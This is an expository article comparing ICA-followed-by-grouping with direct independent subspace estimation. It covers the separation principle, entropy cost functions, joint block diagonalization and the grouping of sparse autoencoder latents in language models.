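# Independent component analysis followed by grouping: the separation principle for independent subspaces and its use with sparse autoencoders

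## Independent components, independent subspaces and sparse autoencoders

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for separating signals observed only as mixtures. Cardoso (2022), in *Independent component analysis in the light of Information Geometry*, describes it as finding an invertible linear transform that makes the entries of a random vector "as independent as possible". Researchers have used it since the 1990s on brain recordings, financial time series and patches of natural images.

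Independent subspace analysis (ISA), also called multidimensional ICA, is the same search for groups of coordinates. The groups must be independent of each other, but coordinates within a group may depend on each other in any way. ISA therefore has to find the directions and also decide which of them belong together. In 1998 Cardoso conjectured that these can be done one after the other, by running ordinary ICA and then grouping the components that are still dependent. The claim that this works is called the separation principle. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz later proved it for some kinds of source in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*.

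Language model researchers have developed a similar procedure. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that reconstructs a model's internal activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary, and then merge the entries that seem to describe one thing. Whether the older theory supports this procedure at all depends on the details of both methods.

### Mixtures and whitening

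The standard illustration is a party. Two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices. Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, write this as

x = As,

where s holds the sources, x the recordings and the square matrix A the weights. Nobody knows A or s. The problem is solvable only because of an assumption, that the sources are statistically independent. ICA estimates a matrix W, ideally the inverse of A, so that y = Wx gives the sources back. It cannot give them back completely. Double a source, halve its column of A, and x is the same as before, so the scale stays open, and so do the sign and the order. The usual convention gives every source mean zero and variance one.

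Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Two variables are independent if their joint density is the product of their separate densities, so every function of one is uncorrelated with every function of the other. Zero correlation requires this only of the variables themselves.

A circle shows how wide the gap is. Take a point at a uniformly random angle θ on a circle of radius √2:

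s₁ = √2 cos θ,  s₂ = √2 sin θ.

Both coordinates have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is zero, because s₁s₂ = sin 2θ, which averages out around the circle. They are nevertheless heavily dependent. If s₁ = √2 then s₂ has to be 0; if s₁ = 0 then s₂ is either √2 or −√2 and nothing in between. Squaring brings the dependence out. Since s₁² + s₂² is always 2, the squares have a correlation of −1, and the average of s₁²s₂² is 1/2 where independence would require 1. (Hyvärinen and Oja make the same point with only four points, at the tips of a plus sign.)

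We now add a second source alongside the circle, a single number u that is uniform between −√3 and √3 and independent of θ. The triples (s₁, s₂, u) cover the surface of a cylinder. Multiplying them by A stretches and shears the cylinder and changes the direction of its axis.

Whitening repairs most of the damage. It is a linear rescaling that gives the data mean zero and identity covariance, and it needs only the mean and the covariance matrix. Write z for the whitened data and Ã for the mixing matrix that now connects z to s. The sources are white as well, so

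I = E[zzᵀ] = Ã E[ssᵀ] Ãᵀ = ÃÃᵀ,

and Ã is therefore orthogonal: a rotation, perhaps with a reflection. In n dimensions that leaves n(n − 1)/2 unknown numbers in place of n², which for the cylinder means three angles instead of nine weights. The cylinder is round again and has its proper size, but its axis points in an unknown direction. Two of the angles give that direction. The remaining one spins the cylinder about its own axis, and no amount of data could reveal it.

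After whitening, the covariance provides no more information about the sources. Hyvärinen (2013) points out in *Independent component analysis* that any rotation of white data is also white, so the direction of the axis must come from some other property of the distribution. Gaussian sources have no such property. Two independent Gaussians of unit variance have a joint density proportional to exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin and is therefore the same after any rotation. In a set of slides, Cardoso (2020) calls the rotation "invisible" in this case and credits Darmois (1953) and Comon (1992) with the exact condition that independent sources are recoverable if at most one of them is Gaussian.

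The circle, like a Gaussian cloud, is rotationally symmetric, so no direction inside its plane is better than any other. ICA cannot find two true coordinates there because none exist. But the plane as a whole differs from the direction of u, and a separation method can use that difference.

### Sources that come in groups

Strictly, the circle breaks the ICA model, since no choice of axes makes its coordinates independent. Hyvärinen regards something like this as the normal condition of real data. Full independence amounts to infinitely many requirements, one for each pair of nonlinear functions, and a matrix has only finitely many entries with which to meet them. The components that come out of ICA therefore often stay dependent. A typical form is a correlation of squares, where two signals tend to be strong at the same moments although their signs are unrelated. (On the circle the correlation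 of squares runs the other way: one coordinate is large when its partner is small.)

ISA allows such dependence. It keeps the equation x = As but divides the entries of s into groups, and only the groups have to be independent of each other. Szabó and colleagues extend the party example to several circles of guests, each talking about its own topic. If every group has one entry, the model is ordinary ICA. Larger groups add ambiguity, because any orthogonal transformation within a group of white sources gives an equally good solution, as with the spin of the cylinder.

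Doctors can record an unborn child's heartbeat through electrodes on the mother's skin, but these also pick up the mother's heartbeat. Each heart produces several signals that depend on one another, while the two hearts beat independently, so *Noninvasive Fetal Electrocardiography* (2021) treats them as two subspaces. It describes running ICA on all channels, after which someone regroups the components using prior knowledge of what each subspace looks like. It lists determining the size of each subspace and automating the regrouping as the remaining challenges. *Multiple Independent Subspace Clusterings* (2019) uses the same approach for ordinary data analysis and cites the separation principle by name. It chooses the number of groups by a greedy search for the shortest description of the data.

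### Entropy and the two cost functions

To compare one choice of axes with another, both methods need a measure of dependence. It starts from differential entropy. For a random vector y with density f,

H(y) = −∫ f(y) log f(y) dy,

which is low when the probability sits in a small region and high when it is spread out. Among all variables of a given variance the Gaussian has the highest entropy. In natural logarithms a Gaussian of unit variance comes to 1.42, the uniform source u to 1.24, and either coordinate of the circle to 0.80, because so much of its probability lies close to ±√2.

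Mutual information is the amount by which the separate entropies exceed the joint one:

I(y₁, …, yₙ) = H(y₁) + … + H(yₙ) − H(y₁, …, yₙ).

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. ICA amounts to choosing the W that makes it smallest. For whitened data the last term drops out of the problem. W then ranges only over orthogonal matrices, and since H(Wz) = H(z) + log |det W| and the determinant is 1 or −1, the joint entropy is the same for every candidate. What remains to minimize is

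J_ICA(W) = H(y₁) + … + H(yₙ).

At a fixed variance, a distribution with lower entropy is further from Gaussian, so practical ICA algorithms search for the least Gaussian directions. Cardoso (2003) showed in *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis* that mutual information under linear transforms splits into one term for correlation and one for non-Gaussianity, even if the data isn't whitened. Whitening sets the correlation term to zero.

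When one coordinate axis lies along the cylinder's axis, u, the three coordinates have entropies of 0.80, 0.80 and 1.24, a total of 2.84. Tilting the axes by 45 degrees, so that one coordinate of the circle mixes evenly with u, gives both of the resulting coordinates an entropy of about 1.38 and raises the total by roughly 0.7. Rotating the axes within the plane of the circle does not change the total.

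For ISA the argument is the same with groups in place of coordinates. Call the groups of estimated coordinates g₁ to g_M. Minimizing the mutual information between them comes down, as Szabó and colleagues derive, to minimizing

J_ISA(W) = H(g₁) + … + H(g_M),

where each term is now the joint entropy of a whole group. One has to take some care with the circle here. A perfectly thin circle has no density in the plane, and its joint entropy is minus infinity. Give the ring a width of 0.1, with the points spread evenly over it, and the joint entropy is the logarithm of its area, about −0.12. The two coordinates taken separately still add up to at least 1.6, so their mutual information is more than 1.7. It grows without limit as the ring gets thinner.

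The two cost functions differ by exactly this kind of quantity. Applying the definition of mutual information inside each group gives

J_ISA(W) = J_ICA(W) − [I(inside g₁) + … + I(inside g_M)].

*Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* calls the part in brackets "a kind of anti-ICA term". The name fits because a good ISA solution needs both low-entropy coordinates, which ICA provides, and as much dependence as possible within the groups, which ICA does nothing to bring about. A search that minimizes J_ICA alone could in principle settle on axes that cut across the true groups. The two aims do not conflict for the thin ring and u, because tilting the axis both raises the sum of coordinate entropies and destroys dependence inside the pair. The separation principle is in effect the claim that other sources behave this way too.

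### Sparse autoencoders and features with several dimensions

Each layer of a language model represents a piece of text as an activation vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own. Sparse autoencoders are the most common tool for finding meaningful directions in the space of these vectors. They build on the intuition, described in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), that a whole body of text may touch on many concepts but any one passage contains only a few.

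The network has two layers. An encoder turns the activation x into a code z, and a decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so every entry of z is zero or positive. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m),

a reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the code. A larger λ pushes more entries to zero. Many recent SAEs do without the penalty and simply keep the K largest entries of the code. An entry of z is a latent, and the column of W_dec that it multiplies is its atom. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, fix every atom at length one in their definition, which closes an obvious loophole: with free lengths the network could make the penalty as small as it liked by shrinking the code and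 stretching the atoms. Since the penalty applies to each latent by itself and knows no groups, the result is a flat dictionary.

A flat dictionary is based on the idea that each concept is one direction, present to a greater or lesser degree. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports exceptions. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and so do the months of the year. The paper defines a feature of dimension d as a function from some subset of the inputs to vectors of d numbers. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, like the latitude and longitude of a place, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. Otherwise it is irreducible.

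The independence condition in this definition is ISA's notion of a group that no change of axes can split into independent parts. To test a two-dimensional candidate, Engels and colleagues estimate the mutual information between the two axes at each rotation angle and keep the minimum, which is close to ICA by brute force. The clause about parts that never occur together has no counterpart in ISA. Two parts that exclude each other are strongly dependent, so ISA would keep them in one group, while Engels and colleagues would separate them.

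To find the circles, they took existing SAEs or trained their own, clustered the atoms by the angles between them, and examined the part of each activation that a single cluster reconstructs. This clearly resembles ICA followed by grouping, since both methods first find single directions without regard to groups and then merge the directions that belong together. If the separation principle carried over to SAEs, it would explain why one can train a dictionary without groups and group its atoms afterwards.

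There are at least three reasons for caution. First, ICA returns no more components than the data has dimensions, whereas an SAE has many more atoms than dimensions (m ≫ n in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)), so the same activation can have many different exact codes. Second, ICA components take both signs, so two can represent every point on the circle, while nonnegative latents need at least three atoms to do so. Third, the SAE loss rewards sparse codes but has no term that measures whether two latents are independent.

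To compare single directions, Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, ran ICA on a million activations per layer from each of three small language models and looked for the closest SAE atom to every component. In the sample they audited, the typical best match had a cosine of 0.42 to 0.44 (1 would be the same direction), with extremes near 0.1 and 0.75. At the low end, the matching latent was inactive on the token where the ICA component was strongest. Yet SAE atoms were clearly less Gaussian than random directions, though the SAE training objective doesn't include non-Gaussianity. So sparsity and independence seem to pick up some of the same structure without being interchangeable.

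An SAE also lacks ICA's guarantee of a unique answer up to scale, sign and order. Training the same SAE twice on the same data may yield different atoms, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved features are part of the cause, because many sets of atoms can represent the same curve equally well. For instance, a small set can span the curve, or a larger one can tile it piece by piece. ICA has a milder version of this problem with the circle, where two runs can return different pairs of axes but the same plane.

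## The case for analysing single components first

Since ICA fixes the plane of the circle but not the axes in it, one can describe a mixture by its lines and planes and leave the axes out, which is roughly what Cardoso (1998), in *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, proposed. He started with ordinary ICA. One can write x = As as a sum,

x = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ,

where aᵢ is the i-th column of A. The vector aᵢsᵢ is the contribution of source i to the recordings. Its size and sign are definite, although those of its two factors are not, and it always lies on the same line through the origin. Even the open order of the sources does no harm, since a sum has no order. In these terms ICA splits the data into independent vectors, each confined to a line of its own, and Cardoso showed that the model is then uniquely identifiable.

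A small extension lets some of the vectors range over a plane or a larger subspace. Cardoso's example was a recording from a pregnant woman, in which the mother's heart formed a two-dimensional component and the unborn child's heart a one-dimensional one. Rotating the axes within the mother's plane changes the two signals that ICA returns but not their vector sum.

Cardoso adapted standard ICA algorithms to compute such decompositions. Lahat (2012), in *Second-Order Multidimensional Independent Component Analysis*, a thesis Cardoso co-supervised, credits him with being the first to ask how algorithms built for one-dimensional sources behave when the sources have several dimensions. In Cardoso's numerical experiments, ICA solved the whole problem except the grouping, and he conjectured that it generally would. He had no proof, but the conjecture is intuitively plausible. A direction that mixes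 two groups carries a sum of independent signals, and such sums tend to be closer to Gaussian than their parts. ICA selects the least Gaussian directions, so it should tend not to select directions that mix groups.

### Dependence between groups and within them

The formal motivation is the relation between the cost functions of ICA and ISA, restated in terms of mutual information. Let y stand for all n coordinates together, and let g₁ to g_M be the groups into which someone has sorted them. The mutual information among the coordinates and the mutual information among the groups both contain the term −H(y). Subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves only the dependence inside the groups:

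I(g₁, …, g_M) = I(y₁, …, yₙ) − [I(inside g₁) + … + I(inside g_M)].

In this form the relation is an identity that needs no whitening and holds for any coordinates and any grouping.

Once ICA has fixed the coordinates, regrouping them does not change their total dependence, I(y₁, …, yₙ). This total is the sum of the dependence within groups and the dependence between them, so maximizing dependence within groups is exactly equivalent to minimizing it between groups. The best grouping of these coordinates is therefore the one with the most dependence within its groups.

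Grouping can't correct badly chosen axes, as the cylinder shows. With one axis along u, all the dependence (a little over 1.7 for the ring of width 0.1) is between the two coordinates of the ring, and putting these in one group leaves none between groups. The 45-degree tilt raises the total to about 2.4, and the best of the three ways to divide the coordinates into a pair and a single one still leaves 1.7 between the groups.

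In this example ICA would choose the right axes, because 1.7 is less than 2.4, but the identity alone doesn't guarantee that. The identity allows a mixture in which one set of axes has a total dependence of 1.5, all of it within the true groups, and another set has a total of 1.0, all of it between groups however the coordinates are sorted. ISA should choose the first set, which leaves no dependence between the groups, but ICA would choose the second because its total is smaller. Minimizing the total is therefore a heuristic until someone proves that no axes cutting across the groups can have a smaller total than the best axes that respect them. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* uses the word "heuristics" and describes it as surprising that the procedure reaches the global minimum in many cases. The separation theorem supplies the proof for sources whose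 entropies meet a certain condition, while for other sources the evidence is experimental.

### Known solvers and a finite search

Supporters of the two-step route also have practical reasons that don't depend on a theorem. ICA needs only the entropies of single variables, and a histogram with perhaps ten bins gives a crude estimate of each. Estimating the joint entropy of five variables at the same resolution takes 100,000 bins, most of which would be empty with a sample of 30,000 points. Better estimators of joint entropy exist, but they take a lot of computation. Researchers have also worked on one-dimensional ICA for decades, and its algorithms cope with high dimensions.

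A direct search also requires choosing the number of groups and the number of coordinates in each before the ISA cost function can be written down, and if the choice is wrong, the search has to start again. ICA's components don't depend on the grouping, so one can run ICA once and try pairs, triples or a mixture of sizes on the same results. In *Separation theorem for independent subspace analysis and its consequences*, Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz (2012) count efficient estimation of the number and dimensions of the sources among the principle's main benefits. They also write that the best ISA solvers of the time were based on it, though they are its leading proponents and so not neutral judges.

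The last gain is in the kind of search. A direct ISA method adjusts a rotation continuously, and in the experience of Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution*, gradient methods of this sort may get stuck in poor local minima. After ICA only a choice among finitely many groupings remains. For n coordinates in pairs, their number is

(n − 1) × (n − 3) × … × 3 × 1,

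because the first coordinate can have any of n − 1 partners, the next free one any of n − 3, and so on. Six coordinates allow 15 pairings, and one could check them all by hand. Twenty coordinates allow 654,729,075. If the sizes are unknown as well, six coordinates already allow 203 groupings. So a finite search isn't automatically an easy one, and beyond small problems the second step needs some form of clustering in place of enumeration.

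Szabó and colleagues use a greedy search. It starts from an arbitrary grouping and swaps two coordinates from different groups if this lowers the estimated dependence between groups. Each sweep tries every such pair, and the search ends after a sweep with no improvement. They tested it on two-dimensional sources, with points drawn uniformly from the shapes of letters. With fifteen letters, A to O, the 30 coordinates can be paired in about six quadrillion ways, but a sweep tries only 420 swaps. With one of their dependence measures, the search never took more than six sweeps.

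Szabó and colleagues score the result with the Amari index, which compares the estimated unmixing matrix with the true mixing matrix. The index is 0% when each estimated group contains exactly one true source, regardless of the order of the groups or any rotation within them, and 100% at worst. For the fifteen letters and 5,000 samples, it averaged 1.54%. The greedy search is not guaranteed to succeed, and they say it is easy to construct cases where it fails and a global search, which takes more computation, is needed.

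In the report that contains their proof, Szabó and colleagues say that the work grew out of earlier computer studies, in which general ISA solvers were no more efficient than plain ICA followed by a search for the best permutation, and sometimes gave worse results. A general solver can do worse even though it minimizes the quantity of interest and ICA minimizes a substitute, because it can get stuck at a point further from the answer than the substitute's minimum. They report the observation in a single sentence without figures, so it is hard to know how large or frequent the difference was. Lahat reviews two later numerical comparisons by other researchers and finds no clear advantage for either approach, though her own analysis of one particular model favors estimating whole groups.

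### Mixtures with echoes and signals with memory

Perhaps the best argument for the two-step route is how much else one can reduce to it. In a room with echoes, x = As no longer holds, because each microphone picks up the present sound together with delayed copies of earlier sound:

x(t) = H₀s(t) + H₁s(t − 1) + … + H_L s(t − L).

Here s again consists of independent groups, and each matrix H holds the weights for one delay. *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution* is about this problem. "Undercomplete" means that there are more microphones than source signals, and "deconvolution" means removing the echoes.

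The solution is to stack. Put L′ successive recordings into one long vector X(t), and put all the source values that went into them, from L + L′ successive moments, into another long vector S(t). Every entry of X(t) is a weighted sum of entries of S(t), so

X(t) = A S(t)

for some large matrix A, and the delays have disappeared from the equation. If there are D_x microphones and D_s source signals, X has D_x L′ entries and S has D_s(L + L′). Since D_x is larger than D_s, a long enough stack has at least as many entries in X as in S, and the mixture is in general invertible. The model assumes that the values of a source at different times are independent. Each group therefore appears in S as L + L′ separate groups, one for each moment, and what remains is an ordinary ISA problem. ICA followed by grouping can take over from there.

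Stacking can make the problem much larger. In one experiment, Szabó and colleagues mixed two sources, the letters A and B, with two dimensions each, into eight simulated microphone channels with random weights and delays of up to L = 30 steps. Stacking turned this into an ISA problem with 240 coordinates in 120 pairs. A direct search would have to find a rotation with 28,680 free angles. Instead, they ran FastICA, a standard ICA program, and then the greedy search. To measure dependence between groups, they took the cosine of each coordinate and of twice each coordinate, then summed the squared covariances between the transformed coordinates of different groups. (Independent groups have zero covariance after any such transformation.) With 75,000 samples, the average Amari index over 50 runs was 0.70%, compared with 0.41% when delays were at most one step. The greedy search never needed more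 than eight sweeps.

The 0.70% can't be compared with results from earlier ISA methods, because those methods could not handle problems of that size. Szabó and colleagues also don't know whether their test sources satisfy the theorem's condition. Their good results show that the two steps can work on artificial, noise-free mixtures where nobody has checked the condition, and they take this as a sign that the theorem might extend to more sources.

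They also tried sources that violate the model's assumptions, replacing the letters with two stereo recordings of Beatles songs. Successive moments of a song depend on each other, so the delayed copies no longer form separate groups, and the best possible result is one large subspace for each song, containing all its copies. The average error rose from 1.07% for the shortest echo to 4.43% for L = 30, which is several times the error for the letters but still small.

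A different reduction is possible when each hidden signal depends linearly on its own past plus fresh random input, as in the autoregressive models that economists use for time series. Póczos, Takács and Lőrincz treated groups of such sources in 2005. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* extends the idea to moving averages of the input and to drifting series that become stationary only after differencing. The procedure differences the recordings if necessary, fits an autoregressive model to them, and subtracts the model's predictions. If there are more sensors than hidden inputs, the remainder is an instantaneous mixture of the fresh inputs alone. These inputs are independent over time, so separating them is again an ISA problem.

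The paper's main test used ten hidden groups, four of two dimensions, three of three, two of four and one of five. These 30 inputs drove a drifting process with 60 observed channels. Using 30,000 samples, and without the group sizes as input, the algorithm ran ICA, estimated the dependence between each pair of components and clustered them. The recovered shapes and the near-block structure of the final matrix look right in the published pictures, but the paper gives no error value. A second test used 4,800 computer-generated images of faces. The algorithm compressed them to 60 dimensions and sorted the components into four groups, which corresponded mostly to the mouth, the eyebrows, the profile and the eyes. The researchers set the number of groups to four, and there was no true grouping to check the result against.

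Each of these reductions ends in ordinary ICA, so a better ICA program improves all of them. But reducing as far as possible isn't always best. Complex-valued signals, which are common in radar and communications, can be rewritten as pairs of real ones and separated with a real ISA method. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz instead prove a separate theorem for the complex case in *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, because in their experience methods that stay with complex numbers are much more efficient. The complex case still uses the same two steps, ICA and then grouping.

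### Reusing trained dictionaries

The practical part of this case applies almost unchanged to sparse autoencoders. Training a large dictionary takes a lot of compute, and many flat dictionaries already exist. If grouping can wait until after training, researchers can look for multidimensional features in the dictionaries they have, as Engels and colleagues did when they found the circle of weekdays. Grouping latents changes neither the atoms nor the reconstruction, so a bad grouping wastes only the time spent computing it.

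Group sizes are an even stronger reason to group latents after training. With built-in groups, one must choose their dimensions before training, when nobody knows whether a model represents a given concept on a line, in a plane or in a higher-dimensional subspace. A single size for all groups will be wrong for some concepts, and trying another size means training again. With a flat dictionary, one can compare several groupings of the same latents. The search is larger than in the ICA experiments, since a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, but a computer can check them all.

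The mathematical half of the case is weaker for SAEs because their loss does not contain the first term of the identity, which ICA at least minimizes. Someone who groups SAE latents therefore has to show in some other way that the first step separated the features. The identity itself still applies, since it holds for any set of variables with a joint density and can be adapted to latents that are often exactly zero by using discrete values.

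## The case for estimating whole subspaces at once

ICA assumes that every source is independent of every other. If the sources come in groups, that assumption is wrong, but the two-step route still starts from it. Two signals from the mother's heart, for example, depend on each other whatever axes one chooses. ICA still chooses axes that make them as independent as possible, and the remaining dependence is used only in the second step, when the axes are already fixed. A method that estimates whole subspaces includes the groups in its model from the start. It doesn't penalize dependence within a group, so only dependence between groups affects where the boundaries fall.

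This objection is compatible with the separation principle. Even if both methods find the same subspaces given unlimited, noise-free data, one may still make larger errors on a recording of 10,000 samples. The case for estimating whole subspaces at once is mostly about such errors.

### Matrices with a shared block structure

Many whole-subspace methods work with matrices instead of entropies. Cut a recording into periods and compute the covariance matrix C_q of each period q. If the sources change in strength or correlation over time while the mixing stays the same, then

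C_q = A Σ_q Aᵀ,

where Σ_q is the covariance matrix of the sources in that period. Independent groups are uncorrelated, so Σ_q has one square block on its diagonal for each group and zeros everywhere else, and the blocks are in the same places in every period. Joint block diagonalization (JBD) looks for one matrix W that gives all the products W C_q Wᵀ this form. The special case in which every block is a single number, joint diagonalization (JD), is a standard way of doing ICA.

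Covariances between the signals and delayed copies of them can take the place of covariances from different periods. For sources with no such structure in time, Cardoso used fourth-order cumulants. Maehara and Murota (2009), in *Algorithm for Error-Controlled Simultaneous Block-Diagonalization of Matrices*, describe the recipe. After whitening, one builds a matrix for every pair of coordinates i and j, with entries

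(C_ij)_kl = E[z_i z_j z_k z_l] − E[z_i z_j]E[z_k z_l] − E[z_i z_k]E[z_j z_l] − E[z_i z_l]E[z_j z_k].

In source coordinates, this is zero whenever k and l belong to different groups, so the cumulant matrices all have the same block structure, as the covariance matrices do.

A small example shows how a method can find the blocks. Take four whitened signals recorded over three periods of equal length, with these covariance matrices in the first two:

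```
C₁ =  1.3   0.1   0.3  −0.1      C₂ =  1.1   0.2  −0.1   0.2
      0.1   0.7  −0.1  −0.3            0.2   0.9   0.2   0.1
      0.3  −0.1   1.3   0.1           −0.1   0.2   1.1   0.2
     −0.1  −0.3   0.1   0.7            0.2   0.1   0.2   0.9
```

The third adds nothing new, because whitening makes the three average to the identity matrix. No entry is zero, and no grouping is visible.

Maehara and Murota's method looks for a symmetric matrix X that commutes with all the given matrices, so that C_q X = X C_q. These are linear equations in the entries of X. Here their solutions are the matrices aI + bJ, where a and b are any two numbers and J swaps the first coordinate with the third and the second with the fourth. A matrix that commutes with X has no entries linking eigenvectors of X that have different eigenvalues, so the eigenvectors of X provide the new basis. J has the eigenvalue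 1 for the vectors (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), and −1 for (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Scaled to length one, these four vectors turn the two matrices into

```
      1.6   0     0     0              1     0.4   0     0
      0     0.4   0     0              0.4   1     0     0
      0     0     1     0.2            0     0     1.2   0
      0     0     0.2   1              0     0     0     0.8
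```

There are two blocks of size two, and neither splits further, since no rotation within a block makes it diagonal in both periods. The block sizes follow from how often each eigenvalue of X occurs, so nobody had to specify them. A single period would not have been enough to find the blocks, because every covariance matrix is fully diagonal in the basis of its own eigenvectors. The blocks appear only when several matrices have to share one basis.

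### Whether joint diagonalization finds the blocks

Ordinary JD on the same matrices minimizes the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, but that sum cannot reach zero. In the first block, the best compromise turns the axes by about 12.5 degrees and leaves off-diagonal entries of 0.25, 0.36 and 0.11 in the three periods. All entries between the blocks are exactly zero, so someone who sees the result in random order can group the coordinates by looking for pairs with nonzero entries.

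No other axes do better in this example. A rotation doesn't change the sum of all squared entries, and the diagonal entries of each matrix always add up to four, so making the off-diagonal entries small is the same as moving the diagonal entries as far from one as possible. If an axis lies partly in each block's plane, its diagonal entry's deviation from one is the average of the deviations for its two parts, weighted by their squared lengths. The separation theorem for entropies uses the same weights. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, and here the best axis in each plane and the axis perpendicular to it are equally good, so tilting an axis out of its plane gains nothing. If a plane had one good direction and one poor one, two tilted axes could both have components along the good direction, and this argument would not rule out an improvement.

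*Algorithms for Joint Block Diagonalization* (Abed-Meraim and Belouchrani, 2004) conjectured that if a set of matrices has an exact joint block form, joint diagonalization (JD) will find it, up to a permutation of the coordinates. This is the separation principle in matrix form. The paper supported the conjecture with simulations, and Theis proved part of it two years later.

Lahat also has a partial result for covariance matrices. She diagonalizes each block separately as well as possible and assembles the results into one large matrix. This matrix satisfies the equations that every JD solution must satisfy, so at least one solution respects the groups. She considers it plausible that all of them do, but this has not been proved. The choice of algorithm also matters. Tichavsky and Koldovsky report in *Algorithms for Nonorthogonal Approximate Joint Block-Diagonalization* that a JD method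 called U-WEDGE attains the exact block solution on noiseless symmetric matrices, while several popular JD methods do not. In Lahat's test with four groups of five, a JD algorithm by Pham also attained the block solution. She points out that her blocks were positive definite, as covariance matrices are, while the blocks in the earlier tests were not.

Cai and Li (2020), in *Identification of Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization*, regard the conjecture as "only partially proved" and propose a method that does without it. They first ask when the block form is unique, apart from the order of the blocks and the choice of basis inside them, and find two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient. One is that no block can split into smaller ones. The other is that no two blocks are so alike that a basis mixing them would serve equally well. They illustrate a violation of the second condition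 with four coordinates whose matrices all have the blocks

```
      0   a            0   a
      a   b            a   c
```

where a, b and c may differ from matrix to matrix, but a is always the same in both blocks. Replace s₂ by s₂ − s₃ and s₄ by s₁ + s₄, and every matrix stays exactly as it was. No method could tell the original groups from the new ones.

Like the search for J, the method looks for a matrix X with C_q X = XᵀC_q that has two distinct eigenvalues. It splits the coordinates accordingly and repeats this inside each part until no part splits further. To find X, it minimizes the trace of X⁴ while holding the trace of X at zero and the trace of X² at the number of coordinates. On the 4 by 4 example, the only solutions are J and −J. Cai and Li prove that the procedure finds the true blocks with probability one if the block form is unique and there is no noise. With noise, they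 prove it for errors below a bound, which gets smaller as a block comes closer to splitting or two blocks come closer to being interchangeable.

Cai and Li's main simulation used ten 15 by 15 matrices built from hidden blocks of sizes 2, 3, 3 and 4. Over 20 repetitions, what remained outside the blocks was about as large as the added noise. Two other block methods left more, especially at the highest noise level, although they were given the block sizes and Cai and Li's method was not. Even the highest noise level was low, with a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 1 for the entries of the blocks and the mixing matrix. Cai and Li did not compare their method with JD followed by grouping, so the results show that the blocks can be recovered without relying on the conjecture, but not that doing so is preferable.

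### Errors with limited data

Covariances estimated from a finite recording are never exactly block diagonal in any basis, and methods that agree on perfect matrices can then disagree. Lahat, Cardoso and Messer (2012), in *Second-Order Multidimensional ICA*, worked out how accurate a whole-subspace method can be in this situation. They assume that the covariances are constant within each period and change between periods. For Gaussian data the most likely W minimizes the average over periods of

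½ log [det(B₁) × … × det(B_M) / det(W C_q Wᵀ)],

where B₁ to B_M are the diagonal blocks of W C_q Wᵀ. For Gaussian variables, this is the mutual information between the groups. The corresponding JD criterion has the single variances in place of the block determinants, which makes it the mutual information between all coordinates. The two criteria therefore differ by the dependence inside the groups, as the entropy costs of ICA and ISA do.

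Lahat and colleagues used the likelihood to derive a formula for the expected squared error of each recovered component. Lahat's thesis adds the formula for JD followed by grouping, so one can calculate how much the wrong model increases the expected error without running a simulation. Both methods find a solution where a weighted average of the correlations between groups is zero. JBD takes the weights from a group's full covariance block, while JD takes them only from the individual variances. When the signals in a group are strongly correlated, JD's weights are poor, and random errors in the estimated correlations affect the result more.

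Lahat calculated the errors for five randomly drawn mixtures with five periods of 5,000 samples each:

| Sizes of the groups | Two-step error divided by whole-subspace error, for each group |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.2, 1.5, 2.2, 2.7 |
| 6, 2, 1 | 2.8, 2.0, 3.6 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 3.7, 1.7, 2.5 |
| 5, 4 | 5.5, 5.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so a ratio of 5.5 means that the two-step method needs 5.5 times as much data for the same accuracy. Even single sources lose accuracy if the others in the mixture are grouped. In the second row, the ratio is largest for the source that ICA models correctly. In further calculations, the two-step method's disadvantage tended to grow with the number of periods.

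The loss in these figures comes entirely from the first step. Lahat chose mixing matrices close to diagonal and started the algorithm from the identity matrix, so the components came out in the right order and she could sum them within their true groups. She also checked that no grouping errors had occurred. Over 5,000 simulated recordings per mixture, the average two-step errors were within about 2% of the formula's values for both Gaussian and non-Gaussian data. A real application would also have to find the groups, and any grouping mistakes would add to the loss.

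However, even the largest two-step error was only 0.14% of the component's power, which many users would accept. The thesis abstract describes the two-step method as provably worse, but in the chapter with the analysis this is only a conjecture based on calculated examples. The advantage of estimating whole subspaces at once also holds on average, not for every recording. The comparison covers only methods that use covariances, so it provides little evidence about ICA programs such as FastICA, which rely on non-Gaussianity. But Lahat raises one objection that applies to most of these programs. They begin by whitening with an estimated covariance matrix, and the rotation that follows cannot correct the errors this introduces.

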